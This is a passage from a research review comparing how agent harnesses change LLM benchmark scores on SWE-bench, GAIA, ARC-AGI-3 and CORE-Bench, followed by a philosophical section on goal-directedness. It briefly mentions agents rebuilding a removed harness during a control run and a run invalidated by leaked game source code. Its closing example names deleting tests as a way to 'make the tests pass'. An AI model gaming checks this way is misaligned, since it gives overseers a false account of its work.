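The system prompt and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A harness with a shorter prompt can still use more tokens overall, because the second term of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, adding about 1,040 tokens per step, and 104 steps in Claude Code, adding about 1,310 per step. The formula then gives roughly 10.5 million tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.9 million for Claude Code. Liu and Han likewise found that the lightest harness used the most tokens with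 this model.

Vats and Golev report a much larger factor, up to 40, but part of it may come from how the harnesses count tokens. On 50 command-line tasks, Qwen 3.6 Plus used 28,142 tokens per solved task in a harness called Goose and 1,147,740 in OpenCode. It solved about half of the tasks in each and took a similar number of turns, 18 and 22. Goose's count averages only about 750 tokens per turn over all attempts. That is implausibly low for a program that sends its instructions and the whole history with every call, so the count probably leaves out much of the repeated input. Vats and Golev also name token accounting as one likely cause of the gap. Between OpenCode and the third harness, OpenHands, the factor was 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other, closer to what Liu and Han found.

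Caching can make the price of a run out of proportion to the number of tokens it uses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated from list prices that the same machine learning job with the same model cost $0.08 per run in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the server could reuse from its cache.

Vats and Golev also found that harnesses changed how a model failed. With both models they tested, Goose mostly gave up after faulty reasoning. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode ran out of time. Some of this reflects the setup, since OpenCode was the only harness without a limit on turns. But for someone who has to check the work, an agent that stops is easier to handle than one that submits a plausible mistake, even if both solve the same number of tasks.

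### Specialised harnesses and bigger model changes

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR mostly uses two general harnesses for this. Critics suspected that it was underestimating models by not using the products built for them, which gave METR a practical reason to compare harnesses.

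In February 2026, a METR researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop. The researcher also ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR harness in which one model call gives advice, several propose actions and several others rate those actions. To compare the harnesses, the researcher resampled the tasks at random many times and recalculated the model's time horizon in each harness. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests an advantage for Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

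The token budget doesn't seem to explain the result, because a budget four times as large barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The type of task may have mattered more. Claude Code and Codex are designed for users who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, even though no user was there to respond. The researcher also thought that small changes to the prompts could moderately improve both products.

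*BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a programming language used in business software, compared two harnesses, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, on 101 bug-fixing tasks, with five runs each. Switching harnesses with the same model made no significant difference in either of two comparisons, while switching models in the same harness made a significant difference in both comparisons.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more combinations of models and harnesses. According to Liu and Han, its scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. Most of these scores come from single runs. Twelve random numbers also usually span a wider range than five, but only by a factor of about 1.4, and the range across models is 3.4 times the range across harnesses. However, the harness made a larger difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which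 passed 9.0% of tasks in OpenHands and 16.7% in Claude Code. That is a difference of only 7.7 points, but nearly twice as many tasks.

Any comparison between the effects of models and harnesses also depends on which ones researchers test. Including a very weak model makes the choice of model look more important, and including a badly connected harness does the same for the choice of harness.

### Larger gaps

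Some reported score gaps between harnesses are much too large to be noise. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, a single model's scores differed by up to 48 points between harnesses.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, ten times in each of two harnesses. It averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The worst nano-agent run scored almost 25 points higher than the best R2E-Gym run. DeepSWE-preview, however, did better in R2E-Gym, scoring 34.4% there and 31.4% in nano-agent. Reruns show that a gap like Devstral-2's is real, but not whether it comes from the design of the harness or from a faulty connection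 between the harness and the model.

The adapter that connects an agent to a benchmark can greatly change the agent's score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on 350 software problems with the model GLM 5.1. OpenClaw scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch in its final answer. A patch must give line numbers and the surrounding code exactly, and small mistakes make it unusable. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and software produced the patch from the result. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

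The full adapter also prepared the workspace and gave clearer instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patch format. In a revised version of the study, with three runs of each setup, the scores were 19.3% and 71.2%. This gap of more than 50 points is a harness effect, since a fix that nobody can apply is useless. But most of it reflects whether the model could submit a usable patch, so it is little help in predicting how two working harnesses would compare.

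Zheng and colleagues also compared seven harnesses, each with a full adapter. This comparison is better evidence for the system view because each score averages three runs of all 350 problems. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the best and worst harnesses were 24.3 points apart. With the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they were 10.2 points apart, from 71.5% in GenericAgent to 81.7% in Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models tested.

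This seems to contradict Liu and Han, who found no consistent winner and differences of less than 2 points with the same DeepSeek model on their larger set. The choice of harnesses may explain the discrepancy. Liu and Han used three mature coding agents, while most in *Claw-SWE-Bench* are general-purpose agents that needed an adapter to attempt the benchmark. The harnesses in *Claw-SWE-Bench* also varied widely in cost. GenericAgent cost $12 for the whole set and Hermes Agent $36, although ZeroClaw cost $99 and scored only 76.1%.

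### A 28-point gap on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, studied tasks other than coding. GAIA questions require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace registered predictions in advance, then ran five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

The first harness was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model planned, acted and reviewed its progress in separate roles. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

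That number leaves out many failed runs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models stopped many of the others, mostly in the two harnesses with a planner. If these runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points (95% interval 6 to 22), which is still too large to dismiss as chance. Counting them as wrong is too harsh on the planning harnesses, but leaving them out may be too generous if the fault mainly affected questions that needed difficult web searches.

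The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and an editor. Opus did about equally well with the two harnesses that shared the same tools. Across both levels, its odds of a correct answer were about 3.3 times as high with Planner-Actor-Rater as with ReAct, and about 3.6 times as high with the planner with an executor. Much of the 28 points could therefore come from the search tool rather than the extra planning.

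Starace switched off reasoning in all five models to save money, contrary to the original plan. A harness that prompts for a written plan may help most when the model cannot reason at length by itself. Without runs with reasoning on, we can't tell whether the gap would remain in normal use. The result is good evidence that a poor combination of loop and tools can make a model perform far below its ability, but it doesn't establish which part of the harness made the difference.

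### Do better models need the harness less?

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, conclude that the harness matters less with each generation of models. They analysed 9,374 trajectories that developers of 19 coding agents had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For three generations of Claude, they compared the scores of one model in two harnesses:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
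|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 33.6% | OpenHands, 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 66.6% | OpenHands, 70.4% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands, 78.3% | Sonar, 79.2% | 0.9 points |

The last row compares a different pair of harnesses than the first two rows do. The second row leaves out an agent from the company EPAM, which reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10 points more than SWE-agent. With that agent included, the gaps still shrink, but less smoothly, from 19.4 to 10.2 to 0.9 points. Each score comes from a single run, and developers submitted their agents at different times, so the harnesses may have improved along with the models.

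Agreement on individual problems supports the trend. The two agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same outcome on 71% of problems, and the two with Claude Opus 4.5 on 93%. Some of this increase comes from the higher scores, since two agents that solve most problems will often agree by chance. Chance alone would produce agreement of about 49% for the Sonnet agents and 67% for the Opus agents. Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible, still rose from 43% to 79%. The Opus agents disagreed on 7% of problems, which is within the range that reruns of one agent can produce.

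Starace had registered the same prediction for GAIA, and it failed. Among the runs without the connection fault, the gaps between the best and worst harness for the three sizes of Claude were:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

As the models got stronger, the gap shrank on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus had the largest gap of the three. Other strong models had smaller Level 2 gaps, at 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

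The two studies can plausibly be reconciled if the effect of the harness depends on how hard the task is for the model, not on the model's general ability. A strong model will succeed at an easy task in any reasonable harness, but on a task near its limit, a better search tool or a second look at a mistake may decide the outcome. If so, the newer Claude models converged on SWE-bench Verified because they had mastered most of its problems, and they might still differ between harnesses on harder work. But Starace's comparison also had unequal tools and no reasoning, so the larger gaps on Level 2 could have other causes.

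High scores can also make a constant effect look smaller. Suppose a better harness multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. This would raise a 50% success rate to 60%, but a 94% success rate only to about 96%. The same improvement would therefore be easier to see on harder tasks, where scores are further from perfect.

This does not fully explain why the gaps between the Claude agents shrank, because they also shrank when measured as odds ratios. The better harness had 2.2 times the odds of the worse one in the first generation, 1.7 times in the second (with EPAM's agent included), and 1.06 times in the third. However, a ratio based on two single runs is imprecise.

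Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of a model near the ceiling. In Liu and Han's experiment, it solved 93% to 95% of the 391 easier problems that all three harnesses completed. It solved 358 of them in every harness and 15 in none, so its results differed across harnesses on only 18. Claude Code was about 2 points ahead of the other two, but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was more room for a difference on the 45 hard problems, but the model solved 36 to 38 of them in every run. This makes a large harness effect unlikely for this model on this kind of work, though 45 problems are too few to rule out a moderate one.

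Tasks that are too hard also hide differences between harnesses. On the most difficult part of *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed no tasks in any of the five harnesses, but its average scores for partial progress ranged from 2.8 in ForgeCode to 8.9 in Claude Code.

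## Does a model trained as an agent need the harness it was trained with?

Most of the harness swaps so far tested whether one harness is better than another. But some developers now train a model inside one harness, as Cursor did with Composer 2, and such a model may be at a disadvantage in others. A low score in an unfamiliar harness doesn't prove this, because the harness may lack something any model would need, such as a record of earlier steps.

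*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates these two possibilities. In simplified notation, the average reward of a model with weights θ in harness *h* is

*J*(θ, *h*) = *C*(*h*) − *M*(θ, *h*)

The ceiling *C* is the best any model could do in that harness, and the mismatch *M* is how far this model falls short of it. A harness that leaves out necessary information has a lower ceiling. Training changes only the mismatch, and a model trained in one harness may have a larger mismatch in others.

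### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

Some of the largest gaps for leading models come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests general reasoning in AI. The player gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline. Anyone can play the 25 public games, while official scores come from 55 semi-private ones. According to *Tycho* (2026), the best model scored 0.51% on the semi-private set when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

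ARC Prize reports scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It shows the model each frame as a grid of text, lists the available actions, and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what this harness leaves out. It discards the model's private reasoning, the text a model generates before its visible reply, after every action. It also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. (*VISTA* (2026) gives the limit as 175,000 tokens, but the two are almost the same, since most of the text is grids in which each character is one token.)

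The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts the history when it gets long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

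| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

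The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the adapter was cheaper at every level of effort. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance.

In the last row of the table, reasoning effort is set to "none", so the model should produce little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. The adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Most of this gain probably came from better handling of the long history, although ARC Prize reports results only for the two features combined.

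Missing information can't explain the whole gap either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness, the highest score there as of November 22, so the harness provides enough information to score at least that high. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 11 points less, although it can solve all the games with the adapter. Those 11 points must come from how Astra used the harness, such as what it put in its notes. The other 19 points could come from either cause.

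### GPT-5.6 Sol and its lost reasoning

OpenAI had already run into the problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol received an official score of 7.8% on the semi-private set. Its researchers reviewed the attempts and saw that the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. Later in a run, it could no longer see the older moves either.

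The researchers then ran the model on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The 38.3% should be compared with the 13.3%, because the 7.8% comes from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compares it with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is a semi-private score. There is no simple way to convert between public and semi-private scores. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as the harder set, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them.

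OpenAI's account supports both explanations. Any player would do worse after forgetting its own plans, whatever its training. But OpenAI also writes that keeping reasoning messages in the history and summarising long conversations is "how our models are trained". A model that can always look back at its reasoning gains little from learning to take thorough notes. Training a model in the Standard harness and measuring how much its notes and score improve could help tell the explanations apart.

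### Custom harnesses

Developers outside OpenAI got much higher scores on the public games by giving models tools. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 85.1% on the same 25 games. The harness prompts the model to write a Python program that simulates the game. One function reduces the grid to the few variables that matter, and another predicts how an action will change them. After each turn, the agent compares the prediction with the result and corrects the program. Once the predictions are reliable, the agent can search for a plan inside the program without using up actions in the game.

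Claude Opus 5 reached 100% on the public games in several such harnesses. *Tycho* was the first, on July 29, with a run that cost about $2,990. NVIDIA followed in August with AVO, which it described as raising the model from a "30% model baseline" to 100%. That baseline is the 30.16% score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which was measured on the semi-private games, so the 70-point difference reflects both the harness and the change of games. The custom harnesses are also hard to compare with each other. AVO needed 6,624 actions and VISTA 7,542, but NVIDIA itself cautions that the two systems differ in more than one respect (news.baeke.info, 2026).

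*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes how hard it is to get clean results. One perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. When Wu removed the harness as a control, the agents rebuilt it themselves. In the final runs, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% in 48 of 50 game-model combinations, so the public games hardly separate strong systems any more.

If agents can rebuild a harness, a specialised one may add little to a general set of tools. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested an agent that runs in Codex with a file system, a shell and Python, but without any code written for these games. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 89.6% in it at maximum effort. These are the same model's scores on the public games in six harnesses:

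| Harness | What the model has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Its own notes and recent moves | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | Python, memory, instructions to simulate the game | 85.1% |
| Rodionov's general agent | Codex with files, shell and Python | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's specialised agent | The same, plus procedures for these games | 97.9% |
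| *Tycho* | A coding agent that can simulate the game | 100% |

Restoring the model's memory added 25 points, and general tools apparently added about 50 more. The runs also differed in other ways, such as their limits on actions and the format of their input. Rodionov's agent received each frame as both a picture and text, while OpenAI sent only text. This difference may matter, since Wu found a game in which the animation between moves contained information missing from the final text grid.

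These scores show that the Standard score is far below what the same weights can achieve. A model may still need its developer's harness, though, since VISTA, for instance, runs Opus 5 through Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex.

### Which score measures the model?

ARC Prize defends the Standard score because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions without more help. Tools would also make the comparison with people less fair, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

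TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further and argues that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", whereas the product on sale is a model. It also points out that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

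OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. The Standard harness also has its own settings, which differ from those most of OpenAI's users get. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agrees. The Decoder reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He sees "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

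The adapter is also closer to human play in one respect. Human players had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they were thinking a move ago, and the Standard harness removes the model's earlier reasoning. But the adapter is different software for each company, so a difference between two adapter scores may come from the quality of their compaction. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard score is better for ranking models on how well they manage with a minimal interface, and the adapter score is a better guide to what a developer can get from a model.

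The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but it may still not test them equally. A model whose training depended on retained reasoning loses more performance in it than one that learned to keep notes. The ranking can therefore change with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness, but Astra has a perfect score with the adapter.

### One changed instruction

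Rodionov also tested much smaller changes. A short script starts Codex and reminds it of the goal whenever it hands back control before the game is over. The baseline prompt tells the model, "Continue working until you have completed your task." The second version tells it to continue only while it can proceed confidently, and otherwise to stop and report the problem. Nobody reads the report, and the script sends the usual reminder, with a suggestion to reread the description of the environment if necessary.

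This one instruction raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 by between 1.37 and 7.29 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. In a third version, the script also restarted the game after each loss, a decision that the model had made before. The model's instructions already explained when to restart, so the script added no information. Even so, the scripted resets closed about 34% to 60% of the gap between the second version and an agent that Rodionov had built specifically for these games. The numbers in brackets are costs, in millions of tokens weighted roughly by price:

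| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop and report | Scripted resets | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

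All four versions gave the model the same facts about the games and ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so neither missing information nor an unfamiliar harness explains these differences well. The models seem to have had what they needed but not always used it.

Rodionov could not rule out that extra computation caused the gains, since in every row the versions that scored higher also cost more. This is a serious possibility for GPT-5.5 at high effort, where the scripted resets tripled the cost. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the resets raised the cost by only 5% to 11% but still added 2.4 and 7.3 points. Higher scores may also have raised the cost, because an agent that reaches more levels has more left to play.

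The second version also did better than the baseline in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but made no consistent difference on Terminal-Bench. The maze results are also a reason to be cautious about the missing-information explanation, because more information in the history did not always help. When GPT-5.5 first worked through seven tutorial mazes, its score on the next maze fell, for example from 63.3% to 58.4% in the baseline version at extra high effort.

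### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce scientific results. The agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and then answers questions about the results. The benchmark's developers ran many models in one harness of their own, CORE-Agent, so that they could compare them. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. They checked and confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

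| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. The developers accepted eight answers they had marked wrong and removed one task that had become impossible, which raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 95%. The harness accounts for only the 36-point difference between 42% and 78%, both under the original grading.

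The developers offer two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Neither hypothesis fits all four rows. Sonnet 4 belongs to the earlier generation but gained 14 points in Claude Code, while the stronger Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent's instructions. Opus 4.1's 10-point difference may be chance, since it amounts to only about four tasks. The benchmark has roughly 40 tasks, given that two failures make up about 5% of it.

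The second hypothesis seems more likely for Opus 4.5, because METR found no clear difference between Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop when both ran Opus 4.5. If the model depended on Claude Code, it should have done worse in the ReAct loop too. The gap on CORE-Bench probably comes from a poor match between Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent in particular.

### Models fine-tuned in one harness

The best evidence that training can fit a model to a harness comes from open models, because researchers know which trajectories went into their training and can test them before and after. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned coding models with the models they started from. Two of the four, SWE-Lego and Nebius, learned from trajectories recorded in the OpenHands harness. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 100 turns per problem:

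| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego did worst in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the tool-call format the model had learned. Most of those runs contained no usable action.

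Part of the drop in scores in mini-SWE-agent occurs because that harness suits these small models badly, with or without fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, losing 72% of its score. SWE-Lego, which was fine-tuned from the same model, lost 29% of its score between the same two harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the untrained models vary less. Those models do vary less in percentage points, but the conclusion overstates the role of fine-tuning.

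Comparing each fine-tuned model with its untrained version in the same harness gives a clearer picture. Fine-tuning helped in 15 of the 16 cases, and the exception was SWE-Lego's formatting failure. The average gain was about 24 points in OpenHands, 20 in Claude Code, 16 in mini-SWE-agent and 6 in OpenCode. Most of what these models learned was useful in other harnesses, but some of it was not. (The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from their developers, which may make that column look a little better.)

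Thangarajah and colleagues think that what fails to transfer is mostly planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. To test this, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write plans for a small Qwen model running in Claude Code, and Qwen's success rate rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. But Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing a plan, so its plans may have contained much of the solution. The experiment shows that a good plan helps, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar planning habits caused the drops.

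Fine-tuning the small model on 576 successful trajectories from Claude Code then raised its score by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The gains in the two unfamiliar harnesses are too small to establish from single runs. The model also did well in a newer version of Claude Code with different tool definitions, scoring 54.6%, so it had not simply memorised the old ones.

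### Companies' own harnesses against neutral ones

If commercial models depended on their training harness in the same way, they should do best in software from their own developer. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested this with 80 private programming tasks, two attempts at each, and a neutral harness called deepagents:

| Model | Developer's harness | deepagents | Difference (95% interval) |
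|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither developer's harness had a detectable advantage, though the intervals are too wide to rule out an advantage of several points. Arjmandi also deliberately included many tasks on which the two companies' systems had disagreed, so the averages don't represent ordinary work.

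The result for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 contest problems. A difference this large between the two kinds of task would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.003), but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

The developers' harnesses were faster. Opus 4.8 reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents and in only one with Anthropic's harness. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a working solution and passed. Deepagents also appeared to cost more per solved task, about 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.5 and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much for Opus 4.8, but the Opus result is uncertain because some usage records are missing.

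Liu and Han ran a similar check with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model solved 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's own command-line harness, compared with between 19 and 23 in the three general harnesses, so DeepSeek's harness made no visible difference. It also cost slightly more than the others, at 1.04 yuan per attempt. This was a single run on a small set, but Liu and Han's larger comparison also found no clear advantage for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

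*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that one simple harness matched or exceeded the scores that companies publish for their own models in 61 of 66 cases, within the margin of error. This was partly because its tools were adapted to each family of models, since no single set worked best for all. The result suggests that strong models are sensitive to the form of their tools but don't need one particular harness. However, a developer's harness isn't necessarily the one used in training, and companies rarely publish enough to tell. The large models may also have trained in many harnesses, or may just be better at adapting to unfamiliar instructions.

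### Training that follows the harness

The strongest test of the training explanation is to change the model's training and see whether the harness's effect changes. *JoMoHa* (2026) tested two versions of one model, from different stages of training, with the same learned harness in the household game ALFWorld. The harness lowered the earlier version's success rate by 4 points and the later one's by 17. In one game, the later version finished in 14 turns without the harness but reached the 50-turn limit with it, because the harness did not record that the agent had already cleaned an object. Both versions had the same information available, so the change from 4 to 17 points must come from training.

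*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained in many harnesses were better than models trained in one at tracking state, recovering from errors and working in unfamiliar harnesses. But Nex-N1, which had learned from trajectories in several formats, still lost nearly half of its score in OpenCode and more than two thirds in mini-SWE-agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites gains from training of between 0.6 and 22.6 points for one model, depending on the harness in which it was tested.

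Missing information is a better explanation than training when a harness discards what the model needs and the score recovers once that information is restored, as when Lewis improved context management in a very small window. Training better explains SWE-Lego's unreadable tool calls and the growing harm in *JoMoHa*. Both contribute to the ARC-AGI-3 gaps, because the Standard harness removes the reasoning that OpenAI's models learned to rely on.

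The two effects can also move the score in opposite directions. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* describes a new harness for simple web tasks that let the model send several clicks at once. The harness raised the ceiling slightly, but it raised the mismatch about ten times as much for a model not yet trained in it, so the score fell. After further training in the new harness, the model did better than one given the same stage of training in the old harness. A developer who had tested the new harness only with the existing weights would have rejected it.

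## Is the goal in the prompt, the loop or the model?

Researchers who run experiments on harnesses and training measure how well an agent completes its task, and they mostly assume that the task is the agent's goal. But "goal-directed" can mean at least three things, which involve different parts of an LLM agent.

In the weakest sense, a system has a goal when its input states one, such as "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts." A prompted model receives this goal just as an agent does. In a stronger sense, a system has a goal when something keeps it running until it reaches that goal. In an agent, the loop keeps the system running, although it usually stops without checking whether the tests pass. A harness can be stricter. Rodionov's script, for example, kept sending Codex back to an unfinished game. In the strongest sense, a system has a goal when it tends to choose actions that bring the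 goal closer, and keeps doing so when something gets in the way. This tendency depends on the weights, and training on the outcomes of long runs is one likely source of it.

A goal in the prompt, a loop for pursuing it and a model disposed to pursue it don't always occur together. If a harness ran a model that produced random commands, the system would have the goal and the loop, but the model would have no disposition to pursue the goal. A chat model that works hard on a single answer may have the disposition without the loop. A model could also be disposed towards something that nobody wrote in the prompt, such as keeping its answers short.

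### What it takes to have a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three levels of explanation. The physical stance explains a system by its physical properties, the design stance by how its designers meant it to work, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. A programmer can't predict a coding agent by tracing a calculation through billions of weights, but can predict that it will open the test file next by assuming that it "wants" the tests to pass and "believes" that the file will explain the failure. For Dennett, this success is enough to say that the agent has a goal, without finding the desire somewhere in the network. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts the intentional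 stance to measure how far agents drift from their goals, and makes no claims about their internal states.

One objection is that the test is too easy to pass. By this test, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add that too many goals fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits the system, and so can't be objective. The same problem arises for `auth.ts`, where "make the tests pass" and "repair the login" predict the same actions until the agent has a chance to delete the tests.

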